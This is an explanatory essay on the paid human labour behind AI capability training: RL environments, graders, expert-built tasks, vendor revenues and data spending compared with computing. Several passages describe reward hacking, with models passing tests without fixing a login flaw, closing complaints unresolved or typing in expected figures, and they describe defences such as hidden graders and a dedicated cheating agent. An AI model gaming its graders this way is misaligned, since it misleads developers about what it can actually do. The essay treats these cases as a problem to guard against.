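# Paid human expertise in AI capability training, compared with safety research's need for people

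## Where people enter the training of an AI model, and the question this raises

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make one by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its continuations resemble human writing. They then train it further to answer questions, write software and do office work. People supply much of the training material: the text it learns to continue, example answers, judgments about which of two answers is better and, increasingly, exercises with a way to grade them. For skilled work, developers often hire data vendors, companies that recruit and manage people such as lawyers, doctors and programmers to produce training or test data.

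Safety research also needs people. It aims to find out whether a model would help someone build a weapon, deceive its users or escape human control, and to prevent that. Given what developers pay experts, an observer might infer that capability work, which makes models better at tasks, is limited by the availability of people as much as safety work is. The question here is whether that inference is correct, and answering it requires knowing what these people do.

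### One model, stage by stage

Frontier developers publish little about how they train their models. In the system card released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), Anthropic lists the training data in one sentence: public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which models or programs produce instead of people. The Allen Institute for AI disclosed much more about its Olmo 3 models, releasing the data and code for every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with 32 billion weights, which is small beside a frontier model and about a year old. The paper shows the order of the stages well but is a poor guide to what frontier developers spend on each.

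In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and each error slightly adjusts its weights. The Olmo model trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, code, scientific papers and similar text, then went through two shorter rounds, one rich in mathematics and code and one with long documents. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) reports more than ten trillion tokens of text for Claude Opus 5. People's contribution at this stage is the text, most of which they wrote for their own reasons rather than on commission from an AI developer.

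A model at this point contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use, since it may respond to a question with more questions. The rest of training, called post-training, makes the model useful, skilled at tasks and well behaved. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still predicts text, but the text now consists of requests paired with good answers. In the early days, people wrote those answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired 40 contractors based on a screening test and had them write demonstrations for a training set of about 13,000 prompts.

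Olmo 3 was trained on about 2.25 million examples with answers written by other models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Some of the requests came from people, including about 76,000 from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots. For one large set of programming problems, QwQ-32B produced up to 16 answers each, and the team kept those that passed tests written by another model, GPT-4.1. Human judgement played a limited part. The team made a small private test by hand to see whether its filtering had helped, and put informal questions to candidate versions before choosing between them.

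The next stage uses preference data, records of which of two answers a person, or a model standing in for one, prefers. OpenAI's contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. Nobody could rank every answer that a model in training will produce, so OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the contractors' choices. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, names the usual method, the Bradley–Terry model. The reward model gives each answer a number R, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

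1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))).

Two options with equal numbers each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and an option that leads by 2 has a chance of about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the numbers to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

OpenAI then used the reward model for reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model makes attempts, something scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. This last step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model had learned from the contractors' opinions and could score any number of further answers. The small human input had a large effect. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

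For Olmo 3, the team also did preference tuning without contractors. It took answers from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, and paired each with a worse answer, so that no person had to compare the two. Ettinger and colleagues found that training Olmo to imitate more of the strong model's answers made it worse, while training it on the contrast between good and bad answers made it better. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, notes that work on reasoning and software agents often skips preference tuning. But frontier developers still pay for it. Anthropic's system card mentions paid workers who help with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The first of these is a capability input, and the other two are safety inputs.

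### A bug fix, carried through

The recent demand for experts comes from the last stage, RL on tasks, whose vocabulary is easiest to learn from an example. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a test task that would work equally well for training, in which the model has to fix a website that lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty.

The *RL environment* is the software setting in which the model acts, here a copy of the site's code with tools for reading files, editing them and running tests. The *task* is the instruction ("reject logins with an empty password") together with the *grader*, which is whatever scores an attempt. Here the grader is a program that tries to log in with an empty password and with no password at all, checks that the site refuses both times, and runs the older tests to check that the repair broke nothing else. A *rollout* is one complete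 attempt, from reading the instruction to the final edit. The score is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, and it is called a *verifiable reward* because a fixed automatic check computes it. The grader replaces the reward model used in the previous stage.

A model learns little from a single rollout. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an RL stage in which a model from the chip maker NVIDIA makes 16 rollouts for each task. If 4 of the 16 repair the login, and a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average score is 0.25. Each success is then 0.75 above the average and each failure 0.25 below it. A widely used method, group relative policy optimization, rescales these differences and adjusts the model's weights in proportion to them, which makes the moves in the successful rollouts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every difference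 is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for the research institute Epoch AI in early 2026, give this as the reason tasks must be hard for the model but not impossible.

No person marks the 16 rollouts, but a person may have found the flaw, written the instruction and the tests, and worked out a reference solution to prove that the repair is possible. Someone then has to check that these parts agree. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passes. Tasks can easily fall short of this. For example, if an instruction asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests check only one folder, correct work can fail. It is more troublesome when bad work passes. A model that can see the tests might write code that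 recognises them and refuses only those two logins, which earns a full score but leaves the site open. This is *reward hacking*, earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a training method for a model that works at the command line. The method guards against reward hacking by keeping reference solutions and some of the checks out of the model's reach, and it excludes rollouts from training when the grader was at fault.

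In 2022 people judged answers themselves, but now they build the system that judges them, which they do once per task however many rollouts follow. This suits software, where a test can check whether an answer is correct. A legal memorandum has no such test, so the usual substitute is a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that an expert typically writes. A *model judge*, a language model acting as grader, applies the rubric to each answer, and someone must check the judge against expert opinion from time to time.

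The same training stage can cover both capability and safety. NVIDIA's single RL run covered coding, office work, search, mathematics and safety.

### Two readings of the spending

Developers with vast computing power still buy expert labour. On one reading this is telling. If computing could do the experts' work, a company with so much of it would hardly pay people, so people must limit capability work as they limit safety work. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, goes further: as models grow more capable, demand for specialised knowledge "compounds". Foody runs Mercor, a data vendor, and wrote this while announcing an investment that valued the company at $20 billion, so his word alone should not count for much. But Barber and Denain, who sell no data, also call the creation of tasks and environments "a key bottleneck", on the ground that without good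 ones a developer wastes much of any extra computing it puts into RL. (Many of the people they interviewed do sell environments.)

On the other reading, the labour is a small input that money readily buys and automatic checks keep replacing. Barber and Denain also give evidence for this. They compare a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on RL environments with a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. The figures are for different companies, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it. One founder also told them that finding the experts "isn't that hard".

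The replacement is furthest along in software. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes a pipeline that aims to build millions of coding environments, each with a script that returns pass or fail, and reports its use on Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a flagship model. Trial runs remove the tasks that are too easy or too hard before training begins. Nobody could commission that many tasks from experts one at a time. Software is also the easiest case, because programmers already write tests for their own purposes and make them public, so medicine and law may not go the same way.

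A company pays for expert work when it expects the work to return more than it costs. Its purchases therefore show that the experts are worth their fees, but not whether the company would stall without them or only advance a little more slowly.

### Three things that "bottleneck" can mean

Strictly, a bottleneck is an input so scarce that adding more of the other inputs yields little further progress. People also use the word more loosely, and Barber and Denain's article shows how easily its meanings can be confused. The article first calls task creation a bottleneck because progress depends on it. A few pages later, the bottleneck is the difficulty of getting more tasks without lowering their quality, which is mainly a problem of managing and checking the people who write them. Spending on tasks, meanwhile, remains a fraction of spending on computing. These claims concern three quantities: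 how much developers spend on an input, how long it takes to obtain, and how much progress would slow without it.

Even a very small project can be limited by time and the supply of people as well as by money. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares ways of labelling the opinions in a set of texts. Crowdworkers finished each study within two days, at a total cost of about £828. Students worked for course credit and took several weeks. Experts took only hours, but they were correcting existing labels. Having them label a large set from scratch would have been costly and hard to arrange, because there are few of them.

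The gap between what developers spend on human work and how much they depend on it is far larger for the text that models first learn from. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would have cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. Even at low assumed wages, it would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training itself. They argue that writers deserve payment. Even if one doubts that conclusion or the exact multiples, the estimate still shows the gap. Developers pay little or nothing for most of this writing and can collect it quickly, but they could not build the models without it.

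Dependence is the hardest of the three to measure, partly because "without it" could mean losing all of an input or only some of it. Losing all human writing would be fatal to training, but losing a tenth of this year's paid comparisons might make no detectable difference, particularly if the developer replaced them with machine-made ones. A useful test is to increase one input while holding the rest fixed, as the Olmo project did. After releasing its model, the team extended RL from 750 steps to 2,300 on the same set of tasks. The score on a test of following precise instructions rose from 47.6 to 68.1, and on a mathematics competition from 72.5 to 78.1, though a measure of general chat quality fell from 74.2 to 69.1. The team stopped because it ran out of computing, while performance was still rising overall, so tasks were not strictly the bottleneck at that scale. A frontier developer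 with many times the computing may exhaust its tasks much sooner.

A fair comparison with safety research needs all three quantities for both sides. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 for help with biological weapons in July 2026, it used only automatic tests. According to the model's system card, Anthropic left out expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw dangerous help from a model, and uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps the people who use it, because Opus 5 did not go beyond an earlier model. Two months later, it again used tests involving people for Mythos 5.1. In one exercise, five biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to work alongside specialists in language models. The fees for such an exercise are probably trivial to a company of Anthropic's size, but finding the biologists may take much longer than paying them. Neither the fees nor the wait gives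 much indication of how much worse the company's judgement of the danger would be without them.

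## What developers buy, and what they pay

Expert-made training data costs developers far more than a test with five biologists, but the public figures come mainly from leaked documents, forecasts for investors and the finances of one vendor. Some figures are a year's purchases, while others are a month's sales multiplied by twelve or the price investors put on a company. These differences are large enough to change how spending on the data compares with spending on computing.

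### The finances of one vendor

Mercor, the data vendor that Foody runs, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. That was 70 per cent more than in the whole of 2025, which puts 2025 revenue at about $360 million. About 91 per cent of the half-year's revenue, or $559 million, came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which most AI products run. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with newer developers such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab.

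Gross revenue measures what developers spend, because it is everything that customers pay, including the money that Mercor passes on to its contractors. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, puts the contractors' share at about two thirds. The summary wrongly gives the 70 per cent as growth over the same months of 2025, but the share fits its figure of 33 per cent for gross margin in the second quarter of 2026. If Mercor keeps a third of each dollar to cover its own staff and other overheads, it can pass on at most two thirds. On that basis, the experts who work as its contractors earned about $410 million in six months.

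Mercor's annualized gross revenue, calculated by multiplying one month's revenue by twelve, was about $2 billion in June 2026, according to 茄子. Customers therefore paid about $167 million that month, compared with an average of $102 million a month over the half-year. Mercor expected this annualized figure to reach $2.8 billion by the end of 2026.

The $20 billion valuation that Foody announced in November 2026 is a poor guide to what frontier developers will spend on experts. It is ten times Mercor's June run rate, or about thirty times the third of it that Mercor keeps. Investors pay that much only if they expect growth, and Mercor expects much of its growth to come from new kinds of customer. According to 茄子, Mercor forecasts that AI start-ups and large companies in other industries will bring in more revenue than foundation-model makers by 2028, and that the model makers' share will fall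 below a third by 2030.

Mercor also forecasts that its gross margin will reach 46 per cent in 2027 and 56 per cent in 2030. Contractors would receive at most 44 cents of each dollar of revenue in 2030, down from about 67. Mercor might reach these margins by paying experts less for the same work, or by selling more software that takes less expert labour to make.

Pay by profession is harder to establish. Kandpal and Raffel cite public estimates of $1 to $50 an hour for data annotation, but these date from 2023 and cover every kind of labelling, including work that needs no training. Lawyers and doctors presumably cost more. At an assumed $100 an hour, $410 million buys 4.1 million hours, enough to employ about 4,000 people full time for six months, or about 8,000 at $50 an hour. Foody writes that more than five million experts in Mercor's network are "getting paid" to train frontier models.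 Divided among that many people, the half-year's pay comes to about $80 each, so most of them earned little or nothing in that period. The network is better understood as a pool from which Mercor can recruit.

Mercor's revenue is only part of the market. Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI sell similar services, and Scale has long supplied OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Other start-ups specialise in RL environments, building imitations of programs such as Salesforce and Excel in which a model can practise office work. One of them, the two-year-old company Fleet, reached a valuation of $750 million in April 2026, according to The Information, but that figure again doesn't show how much developers had bought from it. The two trades are also starting to overlap. Mercor bought an environment start-up, Deeptune, in 2026, so any sales Deeptune makes to AI developers now count towards Mercor's revenue.

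### OpenAI's two forecasts

Two reported forecasts of OpenAI's data costs point in opposite directions. The lower one comes from internal documents that The Information reported on in late 2024. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* says OpenAI expected to spend $500 million "this year" on acquiring training data, and only $200 million a year towards the end of the decade. In September 2025 The Information reported a forecast of $1 billion for 2025, rising to $8 billion in 2030, which is forty times the lower forecast for the end of the decade.

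The starting years probably differ. PC Gamer's article leaves it unclear which year "this year" is, and its estimate of $4 billion for OpenAI's 2025 revenue cannot be right. The journalist Ed Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which he says the Financial Times verified independently. They show revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025. The documents' $4 billion figure therefore fits 2024, and the $500 million most likely belongs to 2024 as well. If so, the starting points are compatible, with data costs doubling from one year to the next, but the later years still conflict.

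The forecasts may cover different purchases, in which case both could be correct. "Acquiring training data" may mean mostly licences for existing text from publishers and social media companies. The higher forecast appeared in an article about teaching models to use office software such as Salesforce and Zendesk, so it probably includes paid experts and RL environments. OpenAI could then expect to pay less for existing text and more for new tasks.

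The other explanation is that OpenAI changed its plans, as it did with many of them in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*, the company expected at the start of that year to use up $11 billion of cash in 2028, and by the third quarter it expected $47 billion. That increase is roughly fourfold, while the gap between $200 million and $8 billion for data is fortyfold. If the definition stayed the same, OpenAI must have revised its plans for data in particular. This is plausible because RL on expert-written tasks was expanding at the time. The published figures do not show how much of the gap comes from definitions and how much from new plans.

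Even on the higher forecast, OpenAI's data costs would grow more slowly than its revenue, which it expected to rise from about $13 billion in 2025 to $200 billion in 2030. Data spending would rise eightfold but fall from about 8 per cent of revenue to 4 per cent. On the lower forecast, data's share of revenue would fall to almost zero.

The public figure for Anthropic is weaker evidence of spending, because the $1 billion or more for RL environments was reportedly only under discussion in 2025. It also excludes whatever Anthropic pays for ratings, example answers and tests. Mercor's revenue is better evidence of actual purchases in 2026, although it isn't broken down by customer.

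### Data beside computing

Computing costs are better established, but they can be measured in several ways, and the choice of measure affects the ratio more than the uncertainty in any single figure.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI forecast training costs of over $9 billion for 2025 and up to $19 billion for 2026. Barber and Denain describe the $19 billion as research computing, which would include experiments as well as the training of finished models. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 show a figure close to that year's forecast: $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft for research and development, which Zitron thinks was most likely the cost of training. OpenAI paid Microsoft another $6.05 billion under "cost of revenue", which is largely the expense of running models for customers.

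Broader computing totals include both uses. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* put OpenAI's cloud computing bill for 2025 at more than $15 billion. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI president Greg Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

Anthropic's figures, which come from the prospectus for its stock market listing, cover infrastructure as well as compute. It spent $8.95 billion on the two in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* lists fees to cloud providers, data-centre space, equipment leases and energy among these costs.

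The table divides spending on data by spending on computing. For OpenAI in 2026, it uses data spending of about $1.5 billion, which is the result if that spending grows by the same percentage each year between the forecasts for 2025 and 2030.

| Data spending | Computing | Data as a share of computing | What does not match |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025: $1 billion | Forecast training costs: $9 billion | 11% | Both are forecasts, and training costs may already include some data |
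| OpenAI, 2025: $1 billion | Research payments to Microsoft: $10.59 billion | 9% | A forecast against an actual payment, and to one supplier only |
| OpenAI, 2025: $1 billion | Whole cloud bill: over $15 billion | under 7% | The bill includes running models for customers |
| OpenAI, 2026: about $1.5 billion | Forecast training costs: $19 billion | 8% | The data figure is an interpolation |
| OpenAI, 2026: about $1.5 billion | All computing: $50 billion | 3% | As above, and the computing includes customers' use |
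| Anthropic, one year: $1 billion | First half of 2026, doubled: $17.9 billion | 6% | Environments only, from a discussion in 2025 |
| Anthropic, one year: $1 billion | Third quarter of 2026, times four: about $40 billion | 2.5% | As above, with the dates further apart |

The best comparison is between spending on data and spending on training, because running a model for customers does not make it more capable. OpenAI spent about a tenth as much on data as on training in 2025. Anthropic's totals above combine training with running models for customers, but OpenAI's split allows a rough estimate. Research accounted for about 62 per cent of what OpenAI paid Microsoft in 2025. If Anthropic divided its computing in the same way, research would have taken about $6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $25 billion at an annual rate. Spending of $1 billion on environments would be about 4 per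 cent of that annual figure.

Anthropic's third quarter may also be unusual. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*, it included $5 billion of capacity secured through short-term commitments, at prices well above those of multi-year contracts. Some of the increase in Anthropic's computing bill therefore came from higher prices, and multiplying the quarter by four may make spending on data look smaller relative to computing than it is. Anthropic may well also have raised its environment budget since 2025.

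Mercor's revenue allows a check that does not depend on anyone's plans for data. In the first half of 2026, all foundation-model makers together paid Mercor about $559 million. In the same period Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing, and OpenAI spent $25 billion if its $50 billion for the year is spread evenly. Mercor's sales to the whole industry were therefore 1.6 per cent of what those two companies spent on computing. If all vendors together sold five times as much as Mercor, the share would be about 8 per cent, and including computing by Google and other developers would lower it. Counting only research computing would raise the 8 per cent to perhaps 13 per cent, again assuming that OpenAI's 2025 split between research and other computing is typical.

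It is less clear whether spending on data is rising or falling relative to spending on computing. Epoch AI finds that computing spending grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI's higher forecast for data spending implies growth of only about 1.5 times a year, so data spending would shrink relative to computing spending for as long as the computing trend continued. But at the pace of the first half of 2026, Mercor's revenue for the year would be about 3.4 times its 2025 revenue, which would roughly match the growth in computing spending. Mercor may have taken some of that business from rivals, in which case the market as a whole grew more slowly.

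### What the bill leaves out

Besides paying vendors, developers employ researchers and engineers who design tasks, build graders and decide what to train on. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025. Subtracting the payments to Microsoft leaves $8.59 billion for salaries, shares given to staff, data and any computing from other suppliers. The Decoder adds that OpenAI was setting aside about $20 billion in extra share-based pay through 2030 to keep and attract researchers and engineers. Spread over six years, that is over $3 billion a year, three times the forecast for data spending in 2025. Counting the developers' own staff, people therefore account for far more than a tenth of the cost of capability work. But most of these employees do not mainly produce training data, and nobody outside the companies can say how much of their time goes into it.

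Users also contribute feedback without pay. ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users by August 2025 and processed more than three billion messages a day, according to Epoch AI. If users rated one message in 10,000, OpenAI would collect 300,000 ratings a day. That is about nine times the total number of prompts for which its contractors ranked answers in the 2022 training described by Ouyang and colleagues. A thumbs-up is worth less than a careful ranking, and much less than a lawyer's rubric, but collecting it adds little to the cost of running the service.

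The largest omission is the text from which models first learn. To price it, Kandpal and Raffel assumed a writing speed of 30 words a minute, with almost no time for thought, and a wage of $3.85 an hour, the median of the legal minimum wages in 167 countries. An hour yields 1,800 words, so

cost = (number of words ÷ 1,800) × $3.85,

or about $2.14 per thousand words. At this rate a novel of 70,000 words costs $150. The result was about 300 times the cost of the training run for GPT-4 and 6,000 times for DeepSeek-V3, which lies well above the range of 10 to 1,000 that the paper gives in its summary. The multiple depends on both halves of the fraction, so a cheap training run raises it just as a larger body of text does. For three of the ten organisations whose revenue they examined, paying for the text would have taken more than a year's entire revenue.

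Claude Opus 5 was trained on ten trillion or more tokens. If a token is about three quarters of a word, that is at least 7.5 trillion words, and by the same formula the text would cost about $16 billion even at the lowest wages. That is nearly as much as the roughly $19 billion Anthropic spent on computing for all its models and customers in the first nine months of 2026.

Realistic wages would make the figure far higher. The formula values the 40 million words of the Encyclopaedia Britannica at $85,560, but the publisher spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition before printing, or about 80 cents a word. Ten trillion tokens at that price would cost $6 trillion. No developer would buy them, because much of the web is repetitive or badly written. A company that had to pay by the word would commission far less text and choose it more carefully. Replacement cost therefore measures the labour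 that went into the text, and probably overstates what a developer would need to spend to train a comparable model.

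## How experts build training tasks and environments

Developers can collect most of their training text ready-made, but they find few usable office tasks that way, so someone has to make them. Banks don't publish their working spreadsheets, and a leaked one would come without the original request or a way to grade a different attempt. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how its team built 100 investment-banking tasks at Handshake AI, a data vendor. The team meant the set as a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing models, but packaged it as an RL environment, and building a training task involves much the same steps.

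One type of task in the set is a spreadsheet model of a leveraged buyout, the purchase of a company mainly with borrowed money. The spreadsheet must project the company's finances, set out the loans, and show what the buyer would earn under different assumptions.

### From commission to first draft

Lau and colleagues first asked 193 bankers which work junior staff do routinely and how valuable it is. The answers determined how many tasks of each type to build, and 15 of the 100 tasks involved financial models of buyouts and credit. A developer buying tasks for training also needs work that its current model doesn't already do well. In *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, Ege Erdil, chief technology officer of the environment start-up Mechanize, recommends using the model for real work and looking for jobs that it can't quite do. *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data*, a catalogue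 from the vendor Scale, likewise advertises tasks on which the best models still fail.

The next step is to set up the software. For the banking tasks, Lau and colleagues installed free office programs and gave the model access to market data and company filings. They hid everything after a chosen past date so that models tested months apart would work from the same facts. Other office tasks need a copy of a commercial product. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, put the price of a simple website copy at about $20,000. Vendors hire overseas developers to reproduce the pages of, say, a food-delivery service, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack, the office messaging program, at about $300,000.

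The higher price is worth paying if it buys software that behaves correctly. *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, by Auriel W, draws on years of reading rollouts, including work on Google's Gemini models. In one example, a copy of a sales program returns customer records several minutes out of date when it is under load. The model acts sensibly on those records, receives a low score, and learns to avoid the correct procedure. In another, the grader rewards any complaint whose status changes to "resolved", so the model learns to close complaints without dealing with them. Such faults do more harm than a missing task would, because training reinforces whatever the faulty software rewards.

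The software also needs realistic contents. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Foody explains how Mercor prepares a legal environment. Lawyers from large firms write a scenario based on a real project and outline the emails, messages and documents that would accompany it. Language models then fill in much of the content.

For the buyout task, the banker who writes the instruction starts from a request that a senior colleague once made. Real requests leave much unsaid, but a grader can be fair only if the instruction includes enough detail. Lau and colleagues left the choice of method and assumptions to the model, as a senior banker would, but added a few lines on conventions that a junior banker would already know. In Erdil's example of a mismatch between instruction and grader, the instruction asks for a new text box on a web form,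 but the test looks for the box under an internal name that the instruction never mentions. A model trained on many such tasks becomes good at guessing what the tests check and neglects whatever they don't measure.

Catching such a disagreement early saves most of the labour. Programmers who wrote tasks for *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of 100 software tasks, first submitted a short draft with the instruction and a grading plan. They built the task only after someone had approved it.

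The banker then does the job personally, which took five hours on average and up to 21 for the tasks in *BankerToolBench*. The banker also sees a model's attempt at the same request before writing the grader, a rubric with 150 criteria on average. Rubrics in *APEX-Agents* (2026), which covers banking, law and consulting, average only about four criteria, partly because many of its banking tasks ask for a single figure instead of a complete workbook.

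### Checking the task

Some developers want a second expert to attempt the task without having seen the solution. Barber and Denain say this matters most when an AI model fails every time, because its scores can't show whether the task is difficult or impossible. A person who completes it from the instruction alone proves that it is possible. For the buyout model, a second attempt would take at least another five hours or so of a banker's time.

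Lau and colleagues relied on review instead. A second banker read the instruction, solution and rubric and returned them with comments until both bankers were satisfied. Two more bankers then had to accept the result. Reviewers are good at catching errors in finance but probably worse at catching gaps in the instruction, since they have just read the solution and know what the author meant. The 100 tasks took 172 bankers more than 5,700 hours, or about 57 hours per task, which is eleven times as long as it takes to do the work once.

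Next, a model attempts the task. Task writers for *ExpertCrowd-SWE* had to show that their own solution scored 100 per cent and the untouched code scored zero, and then ran Claude Opus 5 on the task five times. According to Foody, Mercor scores ten attempts by the model its customer wants to improve, and people and programs then check whether the scores were deserved. In a buyout task, the grader might reject a sound workbook because it uses a different method, or pass one in which the model typed in the expected return instead of calculating it. Lau and colleagues built a grader that reads the workbook's formulas rather than only the displayed numbers, so it can detect a typed-in return.

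The second of these faults is reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to it as the most important quality of a task, and one founder said it takes "many many iterations" to achieve. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developer Reflection AI tried to prevent reward hacking while training its first public model. Reflection built an agent solely to cheat, gave it a list of known tricks, and discarded every command-line task on which it earned full marks with wrong or incomplete work. The company also separated the grader from the software in which the model works, so that the model could not tamper with it. New hacks still appeared during training, and Reflection kept removing the affected tasks as it found them.

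Few proposed tasks survive all this. The experts who worked on *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office work, annotated 1,051 candidates, and the final set has 406. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* drew on 39 authors, but its final 100 tasks came from only 17 of them. The recorded reasons for rejection are mundane:

- four reference solutions that nobody had tested
- three weak, broken or purely subjective graders
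- three tasks or code collections that were too small
- two incomplete submissions
- one impossible task

Most of these failures come from a lack of care more than a lack of expertise. This fits what Barber and Denain heard about management being harder than recruitment. A researcher at one of the newer AI developers told them that it is hard to find people to oversee task production, to keep contractors motivated, and to make sure that they aren't getting a language model to write the tasks. Someone also has to enforce rules like the one in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, which allowed task authors to use AI for connecting up the software but not for the idea or the reference solution.

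Coordination adds to the burden, because the person who understands the work often doesn't build the software. For *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), another benchmark, engineers turn an expert's written proposal into a working task and try it out. If they find a gap in the logic or a missing file, they send the proposal back to the expert and wait.

A shortage of good supervisors is still a shortage of people, but unlike with bankers or doctors, a vendor can train supervisors itself and automate some of their checks. Lau and colleagues ran an automated review before each human one, and Reflection used expert annotators mainly to find where its automatic checks went wrong.

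### What a finished task costs

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. Especially complex software tasks can reach $20,000, but this is rare. In the Sequoia Capital talk, Foody gave a wider range of $50 to $10,000 and explained one way to set a price. If a task takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour, Mercor pays $1,500 and adds a margin.

If experts earn $150 an hour and the vendor keeps a third of the price, as Mercor does overall, a $200 task pays for less than one hour of expert work and a $2,000 task for about nine. The 57 hours behind a *BankerToolBench* task would cost $8,550 in wages alone, so most training tasks must involve much less work. Mechanize's staff say developers will pay more for a trusted test task than for a training task because they run the test task on every new version of a model, while training needs far more tasks.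 According to Erdil, a training run typically uses each one only "maybe a couple of times".

Foody also said that some frontier developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. At $2,000 each, the price he mentioned for complex legal tasks, that would cost $100 million a month, well over half of what all Mercor's customers paid it in June 2026. It would also require a lot of labour. Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026. If one customer had bought 150,000 tasks that quarter, the experts could have spent at most 17 hours on each task on average, even if they had done no other work. One customer might buy on that scale, but several could do so only if their tasks were much cheaper and quicker to make.

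The price also depends on who else may use the task. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive sale costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. An exclusive buyer keeps the task from its competitors, and the vendor has to make up for the sales it gives up. Exclusivity also raises the demand for experts. Bankers can write one set of buyout tasks for five developers to license, but they have to write five sets if each developer wants its own. Some of the spending on experts therefore comes from competition between developers, and would fall if they shared tasks. A market in shared tasks already exists. Scale licenses ready-made sets that it says it can deliver in weeks instead of quarters, and Foody says Mercor has invested hundreds of millions of dollars in data that it sells to more than one customer.

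### Why difficulty must be tuned

A task that passes every check can still be useless for a particular model. The reason lies in how the group relative method rescales each rollout's score. The result is called the rollout's advantage:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores.

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores are spread. In the login example, where 4 of 16 rollouts succeed, it is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one rollout in 64 succeeds, it gets +7.9 and the failures get −0.13 each, so a rare success has a strong effect on the model. The model still learns nothing from a group with identical scores, and the computing used to produce that group is wasted.

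How often this happens depends on the model's pass rate p, the chance that any one rollout succeeds. If the rollouts are independent, all n of them succeed with probability p^n and all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of a mixed group, from which the model can learn, is therefore

1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n.

| Pass rate | Mixed groups with 16 rollouts | With 64 rollouts | With 128 rollouts |
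|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 12% |
| 2% | 28% | 73% | 92% |
| 70% | over 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 15% | 47% | 72% |

This explains a rule of thumb from several of Barber and Denain's interviewees, that a model should pass a task at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. At a 2 per cent pass rate, nearly three-quarters of 64-rollout groups are useful. At 0.1 per cent, about 94 per cent are wasted. Running more rollouts helps somewhat, but at this pass rate, doubling the number per group only raises the share of useful groups from 6 to 12 per cent.

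Experts therefore have to write tasks within a narrow range of difficulty, which depends on the model and changes as models improve. If a banker wrote an excellent task for last year's model, this year's may pass it every time. Developers also keep some tasks in reserve. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0, 5 and 30 per cent, since training on the easier ones may enable the model to learn from the hardest.

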